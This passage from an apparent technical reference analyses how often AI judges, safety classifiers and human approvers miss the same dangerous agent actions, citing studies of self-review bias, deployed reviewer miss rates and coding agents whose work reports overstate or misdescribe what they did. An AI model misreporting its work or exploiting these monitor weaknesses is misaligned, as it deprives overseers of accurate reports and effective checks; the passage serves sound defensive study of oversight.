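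The pattern also depends on which pair of judges we look at first. Of the 29 actions that Haiku and Opus both missed, Sonnet missed 26, which suggests a cause that makes all three judges miss. Of the 49 that Opus and Sonnet both missed, Haiku missed only 26, which suggests hard cases that another judge has a fair chance of catching. A model with a separate cause for each judge, each pair and the trio fits all these counts, but only because it has seven parameters for seven counts, so data from three judges can't show whether those causes are real.

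The 1986 experiment offers a stronger test because its 27 programs form 2,925 triples. The average triple failed together on 1.1 inputs in a million. A common shock fitted to the average pair predicts 12.5, about 11 times too high, and a beta distribution predicts 0.46, less than half the observed rate. No input made more than eight programs fail, so nothing in that experiment acted as a shock to the whole group. But some faults made particular programs fail together more often than a smooth curve of difficulty would predict.

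### How much of the overlap does difficulty explain?

Yang tried to measure the contribution of difficulty directly. For each pair of judges, Yang scored every action by the share of other layers that missed it, then checked how much of the pair's excess joint misses remained among actions with similar scores. The part that disappears is the *difficulty share*. Yang's estimates, with 95% intervals, depend on which layers supply the score and how deferrals count:

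| Layers used to score difficulty | Deferral is a catch | Deferral is a miss |
|---|---|---|
| The other two judges | 53.9% (45.0–62.7%) | 61.8% (54.9–68.7%) |
| The other two judges and the rule layer | 31.8% (21.3–42.3%) | 48.1% (39.7–56.6%) |

Adding the rule layer lowers the share because its misses are a poor guide to which actions are hard for a judge, so they make the score noisier. An earlier draft of Yang's paper treated about 47% as a lower bound. Yang withdrew that claim and now concludes that the data cannot determine the share.

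The estimate can be too high or too low. Each action's score is the number of two other judges that missed it, so there are only three possible scores, and actions with the same score may still differ in difficulty. Some of what remains after sorting is then undetected difficulty, which makes the unexplained share too large. The share can also be too small, because if Haiku and Opus have a blind spot common to Claude models, Sonnet will often have it too, and the method will count it as difficulty. The 38% to 68% left unexplained is therefore not a measurement of β.

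Yang also tested one possible shared cause, the use of encoded or indirect commands to disguise an action. Pairs of judges jointly missed disguised actions less often than plain ones, which does not support disguise as the shared cause. The evidence is thin, however, because each pair jointly missed at most three of the 65 disguised actions.

Difficulty explained more on RedCode, the public benchmark on which every layer missed most scripts. With deferrals counted as catches, it accounted for 76% to 91% of the excess joint misses between the rule layer and a judge, and 58% to 69% of those between two judges. Difficulty should explain more of the overlap between a rule layer and a judge, because they share no model. However, when deferrals counted as misses, the misses of the rule layer and Opus remained significantly associated after sorting by difficulty.

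Alotaibi and colleagues, whose study Yang summarizes, used the same method on seven defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model break its rules. Almost every correlation disappeared after they sorted the prompts by difficulty. Only one pair remained correlated, and which pair it was depended on how they labelled the data, so they too concluded that they could not identify a shared mechanism.

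### What data would settle the question

Larger panels would help most with forecasts for long stacks. In the earlier example, a beta distribution and one with an added 1% floor predict joint miss rates of 3.20% and 3.33% for three judges. Even if the company knew the miss rate and correlation exactly, it would need roughly 130,000 dangerous cases to have an 80% chance of telling the two distributions apart. With nine judges, the forecasts are 0.94% and 1.5%, and about 2,600 cases would be enough. The company would need judges similar enough for the model to apply, and would have to count how many of them miss each case.

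However, larger panels can't show why a case is hard. If 20 judges miss the same command, they may share a flaw in training, or the command may contain nothing that reveals the danger. To separate these explanations, the company has to change a suspected cause while keeping the cases the same. It could show the judges each command twice, in separate sessions, once with an accurate catalogue entry and once with a false one. Because only the entry changes, any consistent increase in joint misses comes from the entry.

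To test the base model in the same way, the company could replace one judge in a pair with one that runs on a different model but has the same prompt, evidence and overall miss rate. If the new pair has fewer joint misses on the same set of commands, the shared model caused at least part of the overlap. If it doesn't, the remaining possible causes are the prompt, the evidence, training text common to both models and the difficulty of the commands.

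Ghanem and Al-Bander propose a larger study along these lines. Researchers would insert known faults into test agents, have reviewers with different amounts in common look for them, and estimate β separately for each type of fault. They would also use panels of increasing size to measure the floor. Until such results exist, a company that has tested only pairs of similar judges can use the common-shock forecast as a cautious upper limit for a longer stack, but not as the expected result.

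## How often models from different developers make the same errors

The company could replace its same-model judge with a model from another developer. In Yang's test, judges from different developers still shared many misses, but most of those judges were Claude models. Researchers have tested more varied panels on other tasks, mainly classifying text and choosing the better of two answers. Their results give some idea of how much the replacement would lower β, if at all.

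### Nine judges from seven developers

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence in each pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct. Two of the models were from OpenAI, two from Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. The models' error rates ranged from 28% to 36% and averaged 32.5%.

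Averaged over the 36 possible pairs of judges, φ was 0.391. To see what this does to a panel, suppose that each judge's error score (1 for wrong, 0 for right) has variance v. The average score of n independent judges has variance v/n. If every pair has correlation φ, the variance of the average is v(1 + (n − 1)φ)/n. Setting this equal to v/m, the variance for m independent judges, gives the earlier formula for the effective number of votes:

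m = n/(1 + (n − 1)φ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Ghanem and Al-Bander used the same panel but got a φ of 0.44 because they calculated it from the number of votes rounded to two.

The effective number of votes was fairly stable. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or adding some randomness to the answers left it between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. It was 2.35 and 2.48 on two other sets of sentence pairs, and 1.99 on a test of which of two answers is better.

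All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. The judges all gave the same answer on 319 items, and 29 of those answers (9.1%) were wrong. Kohli estimates that a unanimous panel of independent judges would be wrong about 0.02% of the time.

Nine judges are also enough for a better test of the common-shock and difficulty models than three judges allow. The forecasts below use only the average error rate and the average φ:

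| Model | All nine wrong | All nine right |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Fewer than 1 | 29 |
| Common shock | 158 | 116 |
| Beta-distributed difficulty | 47 | 288 |
| Observed | 51 | 290 |

The difficulty model fits closely at both ends, but the common-shock model predicts three times the observed rate of joint errors. The nine judges have a joint error rate of 5.1%, the same as about 2.6 independent judges would have, so the panel protects slightly better than its 2.18 effective votes suggest.

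The items that were hard for the models differed partly from those that people found hard. Kohli sorted the items by how much the human annotators disagreed, but the level of disagreement explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. Even on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 votes. "Difficulty" in this panel could therefore include weaknesses that the models share because of similar training.

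A much larger pool shows signs of a floor. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. A difficulty model based on the normal distribution, fitted to the pairs, predicted 2.1%. Seventeen events leave a wide margin of error, and a wrong answer key for a few problems would have the same effect, but the excess is a reason not to assume that the joint miss rate falls to zero as judges are added. (Chen uses the letter β for the rate at which all models are wrong, which this reference calls J.)

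### Another model or another developer

When a company replaces a copy of its judge with another developer's model, it changes both the model and the developer, and these two changes have different effects.

In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) at Amazon varied both the model and the prompt in a panel that checked whether product descriptions support statements such as "the colour is silver". The panel had seven models from seven developers, each with three different prompts, which made 21 judges. The average correlation (φ) was 0.53 between judges that used the same model with different prompts, and 0.34 between judges that used different models.

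If these correlations held for two judges that each miss 10% of dangerous actions, both would miss the same action 5.8% of the time if they were one model with two prompts, and 4.1% of the time if they were models from two developers. Replacing one of the same-model judges with another developer's model would therefore remove about 30% of the joint misses, but the joint miss rate would still be about four times the 1% expected from independent judges.

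Both correlations may be underestimates. Scarinci and colleagues accepted 89% of the reference labels without human review because the panel's majority agreed with them, so an error shared by most of the panel could be counted as correct. But an expert checked 100 of the unanimous verdicts and overturned none, which puts the error rate below about 3%, well below Kohli's 9.1%. How far a company can trust agreement between models therefore depends on the task.

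In Kohli's panel, error correlation depended much more on which two models were paired than on whether they had the same developer. The two same-developer pairs had φ of 0.437 and 0.435, while pairs from different developers averaged 0.389. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different developers, and the highest was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.603. The lowest reported correlation was 0.161, between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 4 Scout.

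In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) measured how often two models both accept the same false claim, which is closer to a joint miss. They used 15 open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) from five families. To compare families, they trained simple classifiers called probes to read a verdict from each model's internal activity. In the three families with more than one model, φ was 0.36 for pairs within a family and 0.30 for pairs across families with one type of probe, and 0.42 and 0.38 with another. Joint errors fell from 9.8% of false claims within families to 8.9% across families with the first type, and stayed at 8.4% with the second.

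The effect on joint errors is small because J also includes the product of the two error rates, which does not depend on φ. That product made up about half of J in these pairs. Gorbett and colleagues found that joint errors ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs and datasets, so changing the model family had only a minor effect by comparison.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested six leading models on 400 pairs of answers and found no benefit from using different providers. The average correlation (φ) was 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models and 0.42 between models from different providers. On a second dataset, about safety, the corresponding figures were 0.32 and 0.42.

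Changing the model also reduced shared errors more than changing the developer did on estimation problems, such as guessing how many piano tuners work in a city. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that the numerical errors in two answers had a correlation of 0.91 when the answers came from the same model and 0.59 when they came from different models. The errors of models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than those of models from different families.

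### Converting the correlations to beta factors

The earlier common-shock formula, β = φ/(1 − p(1 − φ)), converts each correlation φ to β using the error rate p from the same comparison. With Kohli's φ of 0.391 and average error rate of 0.325, β is 0.391/(1 − 0.325 × 0.609), or 0.49. If the same φ applied to judges that miss 10% of dangerous actions, β would be 0.42. The next table does the same for the other comparisons. Its last column assumes that φ would stay the same at a miss rate of 10%.

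| Task | Pair of judges | φ | Error rate | β at that rate | β at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product data | Same model, different prompts | 0.53 | 12% | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Product data | Different developers | 0.34 | 12% | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Sentence pairs | Same developer, different models | 0.44 | 33% | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Sentence pairs | Different developers | 0.39 | 33% | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| False claims | Same family, different models | 0.36 | 21% | 0.42 | 0.39 |
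| False claims | Different families | 0.30 | 21% | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Better of two answers | Same developer, different leading models | 0.40 | 13% | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Better of two answers | Different developers, leading models | 0.42 | 11% | 0.45 | 0.45 |

When the second safeguard is the same model with a different prompt, replacing it with another developer's model lowers β by about 0.2. A different model from the same developer would probably achieve most of that reduction, since changing developers as well lowers β by at most a further 0.07 in this table. No study here measured all three kinds of pair on one task, so the comparison between tasks is rough.

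A company whose judges miss 10% of actions would set the shared-cause probability c at 4.9% if it copied Kohli's β of 0.49, but at 4.2% if it converted φ at that miss rate.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 350 models and reports widely quoted figures for how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, this happened 60% of the time, against 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, it happened 42% of the time, against 13%. These results are strong evidence that models share misconceptions, but they cannot go into the table because β requires the rate at which both models are wrong, which these figures don't measure. For judges that can only allow or block, the agreement rate would always be 100%,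 because there is only one wrong answer to give on a dangerous action.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro when they forecast the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Spiro interprets this as three models acting like "a single oracle with noise", but the correlation is little evidence of how much the models have in common, because the same outcome enters every model's error. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not). Two forecasters who drew their probabilities independently at random between 0 and 1, for events that happen half the time, would have an error correlation of 0.75. A company should therefore not use 0.77 as φ.

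### Do stronger models make more similar errors?

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models were more likely to choose the same wrong answer, even after accounting for whether they shared a developer. On a leaderboard of 71 models, sharing a developer raised a pair's agreement on wrong answers by 2.2 percentage points, while agreement rose by 13.5 points if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On a larger leaderboard, sharing a developer added 6.6 points and the same increase in accuracy added 5.0.

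Newer models show a similar pattern. Hossain and colleagues' main panel had ten judges, made up of five modest-sized open-weight models with two prompt styles each. The judges were wrong on about 37% of the pairs, had an average φ of 0.21, and were equivalent to 3.51 independent votes. At that error rate, this φ gives a β of 0.29. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were wrong on only about 8%, but their φ was 0.56, which gives a β of 0.58. When one of the three was wrong, another was also wrong 64% of the time, nearly eight times the rate expected from independent judges.

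Part of this difference may come from errors in the reference answers. When a reference answer is wrong, accurate judges will all disagree with it and be marked wrong together. Suppose that 2% of the reference answers are wrong and that the judges otherwise err independently. Then φ would be about 0.20 for judges with a measured error rate of 8%, and below 0.01 for judges with a rate of 37%. Hossain and colleagues' test of label noise does not settle this, because they ran it on the ten weaker judges, where wrong labels have little effect on φ.

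Wrong labels are a less convincing explanation for the results on their safety dataset. GPT, Claude and Grok were wrong on 29% of the pairs in that dataset, and φ was 0.60. A few wrong labels would barely change φ at that error rate. The three models may instead share a view of what is safe that differs from the annotators'. These shared errors would still matter to a company that agreed with the annotators.

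Hossain and colleagues also checked whether the strong models were failing on the same hard pairs. When they grouped the original 400 pairs by how many open-weight judges got them wrong, φ between the six leading models was almost unchanged, at 0.47. It fell to 0.28 when they grouped the pairs by how many of the other leading models got them wrong. Some pairs therefore seem to be hard for strong models in particular.

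Evidence from Colombian law also suggests, though less clearly, that models from different developers make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, though there were only five questions that all 15 models got wrong. When the researchers grouped the models by how often their answers matched, Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, matching answers include correct ones, so two accurate models will look similar even if their errors don't overlap.

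If strong models do share more errors, a weaker one might be a useful second judge. In the preference test, the average φ between a leading model and an open-weight one was only 0.07. At the average error rates, an open-weight judge that is wrong on 34% of pairs would catch about 57% of a leading model's errors, while a second leading model from a different developer, wrong on only 11%, would catch about 52%. However, the weaker judge would probably block far more harmless actions.

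### Choosing for different errors

Since the developer's name is a poor guide, a company needs another way to find a judge whose misses differ from its current judge's. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) propose comparing how models write. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well a file-compression program could compress two models' answers together. If one answer helps the program compress the other, the two share patterns of wording and structure.

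After adjusting for answer length, answer meaning and model accuracy, one study found that pairs of models with less in common were less likely to give the same wrong answer on ten unrelated benchmarks. The average correlation was modest, at −0.22. Panels of five models chosen for having less in common gave about 10% fewer wrong majority verdicts than equally capable panels. This method needs no labelled cases, so a company could use it to shortlist models before running a joint test.

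Using a different type of model may reduce shared errors more than using a model from a different developer. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) compared chat-style language models with RoBERTa, an older type of model that researchers train on labelled examples of the task. In one task, the chat-style models shared 52% of their errors on average, compared with about 13% if their errors had been unrelated. RoBERTa made different errors, apparently because it relied more on the labelled examples and less on what it had learned earlier. A classifier trained on the company's own past commands might differ from its judges in the same way, but it would also need to be accurate on the commands they miss.

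Changing the prompt sometimes has a similar effect, but less reliably. In the panel of ten open-weight judges, the prompts asked either for the better of two answers or for a score for each. On one dataset, pairs of judges that used the same model with different prompts had an average φ of 0.14, compared with 0.21 for pairs that used different models. On another dataset, the average φ was 0.19 higher for the same-model pairs.

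### From text judgements to dangerous actions

Most of these studies count every error, including the equivalent of blocking a harmless action. The company needs the correlation between misses alone, which could be higher or lower. The study of false claims comes closest to measuring this because it counts only false claims that a model accepts, but judging a claim does not require working out what a command would do.

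Many of the shared errors also occur on questions where people disagree. Of the 51 items that all nine of Kohli's judges got wrong, 36 came from the third of the items on which the human annotators disagreed most, and only five from the third on which they agreed most. Whether a database is live usually has a definite answer, so disputed answers should inflate the correlation less in the company's own test. But a proposed command may reach both judges with the same false catalogue entry, which would add shared misses. These studies could not detect such misses because a sentence pair contains everything a judge needs.

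Every judge in Kohli's panel read the same prompt and text, so the correlations between judges from different developers also reflect any errors that the prompt or text caused. A company that gave its second judge separate evidence might therefore gain more from that judge than these figures suggest.

These studies also measure only the correlation between judges' errors. Switching one judge to a different developer's model could make that judge less likely to repeat the agent's misreading, even if the switch barely changed the correlation between the two judges.

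## When one model checks its own work and summarizes it for a human

In the database example, the agent's base model proposes the deletion, judges it and writes the summary that the employee reads. To model the link from agent to judge, the company needs the judge's *conditional miss rate*, which is its miss rate on dangerous commands that this agent proposed. The company uses this rate as the judge's p in the stack. To model the link from judge to employee, it needs β.

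### Reviewing in a new session or in the same one

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) compared how ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI reviewed their own actions in the same session and in a new one. In one test, a model wrote a software patch and rated its correctness in the same reply, in answer to a follow-up question in the same session, or in a new session where the patch appeared in a user's message.

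Khullar and colleagues measured the ratings by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen working patch above a randomly chosen failing one. AUROC was 0.99 in a new session, 0.92 for the follow-up question and 0.89 in the same reply. It stayed at 0.99 when Claude Sonnet 4 rated patches by GPT-5 that the prompt presented as Sonnet's own. A company that tests its judge only on other models' work would therefore miss the drop in AUROC.

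The share of failing patches that get through depends on the score a patch needs to pass, so AUROC alone doesn't give a miss rate. If the ratings of working and failing patches follow normal curves of equal width, and the company accepts rejecting 5% of working patches, the judge misses roughly 5% of failing patches in a new session, 37% with a follow-up question and 46% in the same reply.

In another test, the researchers planted comments in the code that led models to write insecure patches. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when reviewing it in the original session as in a new one. This is a ratio of conditional miss rates, so neither rate can be calculated from it alone. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of its own leak of a confidential document 0 out of 10 in the original session and 9 or 10 in a new one.

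Telling the model who wrote the patch typically changed the score by less than half a point on the ten-point scale, and extra reasoning had no consistent effect. Neither hiding the author's name nor adding reasoning is therefore a substitute for a new session.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, gave 14 open-weight models a question with a wrong answer, placed either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. Only the position of the wrong answer differed. On average, the models' correction rate was 64.5% lower when the error was in their own reply. For a model that corrects 80% of errors in a user's message, the same relative drop would raise the miss rate from 20% to 72%.

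Tsui attributes the gap to ordinary instruction datasets, which contain almost no examples of a writer catching a mistake halfway through. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on 5,306 examples, most of which contained such corrections, reduced its gap by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after an error also helped. In non-reasoning mode, Qwen3-32B corrected 4.5% of errors in its own reply without the added word and 79% with it. In reasoning mode, it corrected 89%. This doesn't necessarily contradict Khullar and colleagues' result on reasoning, because correcting an answer while still writing it is a different task from rating a finished action.

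### Errors that survive a new session

A new session removes the effect of position, but the model still has the same knowledge. Tsui also collected errors that models had made on their own and left uncorrected in mathematics and factual answers. When the same errors appeared in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%, a conditional miss rate of 89% to 96%.

That is hard to reconcile with the nearly perfect ratings in the patch test. The tasks differ, and so do the requests. In Tsui's main experiment, nobody asked the models to look for a mistake, while Khullar and colleagues asked for a score. The company asks its judge an explicit question, as in the patch test, but a false belief about what a database is for is more like a factual error than a bug. Together, the two studies are consistent with almost any conditional miss rate for a same-model judge, so the company has to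 measure the rate for its own judge.

The judge's method also matters, because a judge that solves the problem again and compares answers will approve the agent's error whenever it reaches the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues graded models by using another model's answers as the key. The grader passed wrong answers that it shared, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer or family.

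*Self-preference* is a related bias where a model favours its own output over alternatives. Khullar and colleagues cite earlier work that linked it to GPT-4's ability to recognize its own text, and other work that traced it to a preference for text that is more predictable to the model. These results don't provide a miss rate for a judge that reads a single command with nothing to compare it to.

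Showing a model new evidence can help it check its own work when starting a new session doesn't. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. In one setup, the agent saw a list of its file changes after each command and could reverse them. It reversed changes in 66 runs, and 36 of the 102 runs ended in harm. If we count every harmful run as a miss, the agent's conditional miss rate was 35%.

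In another arrangement, a separate approver saw each command's effects before they became permanent, and only seven runs ended in harm. Both arrangements used the same agent inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. But the approver ran on a different developer's model and decided earlier, so independence alone may not explain the fivefold difference.

Wu and colleagues also varied what the approver read:

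| What the approver read | Harmful runs | Harmless commands blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Command and full conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |
| Command, full conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Showing the approver the effects made the largest difference. Adding the conversation as well seems to have made the approver worse, although the gap is small, with one harmful run without it and eight with it. In one task, a routine database migration also dropped three tables, and the approver blocked it because the database file shrank from 32 KB to 20 KB. The company in the example could not copy this method directly, because a deletion at a cloud provider happens outside the test container and nobody can roll it back.

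### Published miss rates of deployed reviewers

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published figures for a product in which one model reviews the actions of an agent from the same developer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reviews risky actions in place of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a similar reviewer for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports later tests, and *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) reports an independent test of Anthropic's product.

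| Reviewer | Dangerous cases | The agent's own errors? | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 52 actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Yes, from employees' sessions | 17% |
| Claude Code | 1,000 generated attempts to leak data | No | 5.7% |
| Claude Code, independent test | Actions on deliberately ambiguous tasks | Yes, but on tasks written for the test | 81% |
| Claude Code, later version | Commands planted in 1,053 testers' sessions | No | 11% |
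| Claude Code, later version | Attacks that Apollo Research inserted into real sessions | No | 7% |
| Codex | Synthetic actions that went beyond what the user wanted | No | 9.7% |
| Codex | Synthetic attacks through planted instructions | No | 0.7% |

Only the first row measures a conditional miss rate on errors from ordinary use. With 52 cases, the Wilson interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The sample could also make the classifier look too good, because it includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later. It leaves out any error that misled the agent, the classifier and everyone else.

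The independent test found a far higher miss rate for the same product. Its tasks left the scope or the risk of an action unclear, so the result reflects how the gate handles ambiguity, not its average miss rate. The test also covered the whole system, including file edits inside the project, which Claude Code allows without calling the classifier. The Codex reviewer similarly checks only requests to leave the agent's restricted environment, which were 720 of 10,000 actions in an example from OpenAI. A company has to count dangerous actions that never reach the judge as misses.

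These figures limit what share of the agent's errors can come from causes that also defeat the reviewer, though they don't determine β. Every error from such a cause is a miss, so that share can't exceed the reviewer's conditional miss rate. In Anthropic's sample of 52, the limit is 17%, or 30% at the upper end of the interval, far below the 90% that Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed for a checker from the same family. On the ambiguous tasks, the limit is 81%, which would allow a value close to their assumption.

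Anthropic explains how the classifier's two stages produce the 17% miss rate. Both stages read the same material. The first quickly decides whether to flag an action, and if it does, the second reasons at length and can reverse the decision. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of the 52 actions, so the second must have reversed about one in nine correct flags. The second stage also reduced the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The database agent's judge could make the same mistake by treating a request to cut the cloud bill as permission to delete.

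The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes everything else the agent writes so that it can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. When Anthropic included the agent's messages and tool outputs, the classifier did worse on the actions that went beyond what users wanted.

### How faithfully agents describe their own work

The employee in the database example, by contrast, has only the agent's account to read. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such accounts with logs from 5,851 real coding sessions, most of them in Claude Code. The agents' final reports mentioned about one action in eleven. These omissions are partly unavoidable, since a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims.

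The reports were also biased toward the plan. When an agent followed its plan, the report resembled what it had done, but the further the agent departed from the plan, the more the report resembled the plan instead. An employee who had approved the plan could read the report, find that the two matched, and have no reason to look further.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports against the records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37%). In a separate collection of 339 such claims, which agents admitted after users challenged them, 69% overstated what the agent had achieved. Another 8% attached real evidence to the wrong thing. For example, one agent reported that a new version was running and healthy in production, but the successful health check was for the previous version.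 The database agent makes a similar mistake when it describes a live database as a disused test copy.

The 37% comes from reports on hours of finished work, so it is not the rate at which approval summaries mislead. The summary an employee reads before approving a command describes only that command, which has not run yet. A short summary has less to leave out, but it can still repeat the agent's mistake about what the command will affect.

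A second model may not catch a false report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had Claude Haiku 4.5 check claims against the logs, then coded 99 of its verdicts by hand. Of the 63 claims they judged unsupported, the model had accepted 37, a miss rate of 59% (46% to 70%). They chose the sample to cover every type of verdict, so the rate for all claims could differ. They also didn't test a checker from another model family, so we can't tell how much of the leniency came from the shared family.

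The checker's instructions can greatly affect how many false claims it misses. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra each report with the record of the work and asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. It missed 40% of them. When they gave the same model a procedure based on the types of false claim they had found, it missed 13% and raised fewer false alarms.

### Why the employee's misses depend on the judge's

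A misleading summary links the employee to the judge if two conditions hold. The summary must mislead more often when the judge is wrong, and a misleading summary must make the employee more likely to approve. Let s₁ be the share of the judge's misses in which the summary also misleads, and s₀ the share of its catches in which it does. The employee approves a dangerous command with probability a after a misleading summary and b after an accurate one. Then

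P(employee misses | judge misses) = s₁a + (1 − s₁)b

P(employee misses | judge catches) = s₀a + (1 − s₀)b

The difference between the two is (s₁ − s₀)(a − b). It is zero if the summary's errors are independent of the judge's, or if the employee ignores the summary.

None of the studies above measured these four quantities, so the numbers below are illustrative. Suppose the judge misses 200 of 1,000 dangerous commands. The summary is misleading for 80% of those 200 and only 10% of the other 800, because the same misreading usually causes both errors. The employee approves 95% of commands after a misleading summary and 40% after an accurate one.

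| Judge | Summary | Commands | Employee approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses | Misleading | 160 | 152 |
| Misses | Accurate | 40 | 16 |
| Catches | Misleading | 80 | 76 |
| Catches | Accurate | 720 | 288 |

The employee approves 532 of the 1,000 commands, a miss rate of 53%. But among the 200 that get past the judge, the employee approves 168, or 84%. Multiplying the two layers' overall miss rates would predict 106 joint misses instead of 168.

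Under the common-shock model, the judge's β is the proportion by which the employee's catch rate falls when the judge misses. The employee catches 16% of the commands that the judge missed and 54.5% of those it caught, so

β = 1 − 0.16/0.545 = 0.71

The same shared cause accounts for about 27% of the employee's misses, because the employee misses many more commands than the judge.

### What people do when they see the command

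Anthropic's later test provides real counts for a person and a judge, although the person saw the command itself. The company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The classifier judged the same commands:

| | Classifier missed | Classifier blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tester approved | 110 | 800 |
| Tester blocked | 6 | 137 |

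The testers missed 86% of the commands overall, and 95% (110 of 116) of those that the classifier missed. By the formula above, the classifier's β is 1 − (6/116)/(137/937), or 0.65. The 95% interval is wide, from about 0.2 to 0.84, because the testers caught only six of the commands that the classifier missed. The testers read the commands themselves, so a summary could not have caused this dependence. Some commands were probably harder to recognize as dangerous than others, as in the difficulty model.

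Although β is high, assuming independence predicts 100 joint misses, close to the 110 that the test found. Dependence could add few joint misses because the testers missed so many commands. Even if they had approved every command that the classifier missed, there would have been only 116 joint misses. Adding the testers as a second check after the classifier would have lowered the miss rate from 11.0% to 10.4%.

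The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them careless. But Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, though most of these are probably harmless. The testers' attention also faded during a session, and the share of dangerous commands they blocked fell from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The format of the request may matter, since users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, although people reject plans for many reasons besides danger.

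Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich summarize other research on how people oversee agents. In interviews, 17 developers said they relied on spot checks and rules of thumb instead of full reviews. In another set of studies, an interface meant to help people find an agent's errors increased their confidence more than their accuracy.

Replacing the summary with the raw command would therefore help the company with the database only if the employee read the command carefully. In the illustration, an employee who approved 40% of dangerous commands, whether or not the judge had missed them, would reduce the joint misses from 168 to 80. An employee who read the raw command the way Anthropic's testers did, missing 86% of dangerous commands, would leave about 173.

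The company can test this in the same trials it uses to measure the judge's conditional miss rate. Someone would check each summary for accuracy. The company would then show some employees the summary and others the command with the database's recent traffic. The commands should appear among ordinary requests, both early and late in the day, because employees who expect a dangerous command will look harder than they normally do at work.

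## Setting a value without failure data

A company may have to choose β without data on how often its layers fail together. It might be adding a new judge next week, or its judges might miss so rarely that a test produces no joint misses. Engineers often lack this data too. Of the 20 beta-factor models that Govardhan Rao and colleagues reviewed, nine base β on failure records, nine on experts' assessments of a system's defences, and two on a combination of both. Other methods avoid estimating β by assuming the worst or by limiting the reliability anyone may claim for a redundant system.

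### The IEC 61508 checklist

Annex D of IEC 61508-6 converts the answers to 37 yes-or-no questions into a value of β. A draft by IEC (1997), the International Electrotechnical Commission, shows how the scoring works. Each "yes" earns points, and a higher total gives a lower β. For a logic system, the part that reads the sensors' signals and decides whether to act, the points are:

| Category | Maximum points | Example of a measure that earns points |
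|---|---|---|
| Separation | 10 | The channels are in separate cabinets (3) |
| Diversity and redundancy | 20 | One channel is electronic and the other uses relays (7) |
| Simplicity and experience | 10 | The same hardware has run in similar conditions for over five years (2.5) |
| Analysis of failures | 10 | Engineers analyse every field failure and improve the design (4) |
| Procedures | 10 | Staff maintain the channels at different times (2) |
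| Training | 10 | Designers have learned how common-cause failures arise (5) |
| Environmental control | 10 | Temperature, dust and vibration stay within the tested range (4) |
| Environmental testing | 20 | The system has passed tests for heat, vibration and electrical interference (20) |

The total determines β:

| Total points | β for a logic system | β for sensors and actuators |
|---|---|---|
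| Under 45 | 5% | 10% |
| From 45 up to 70 | 2% | 5% |
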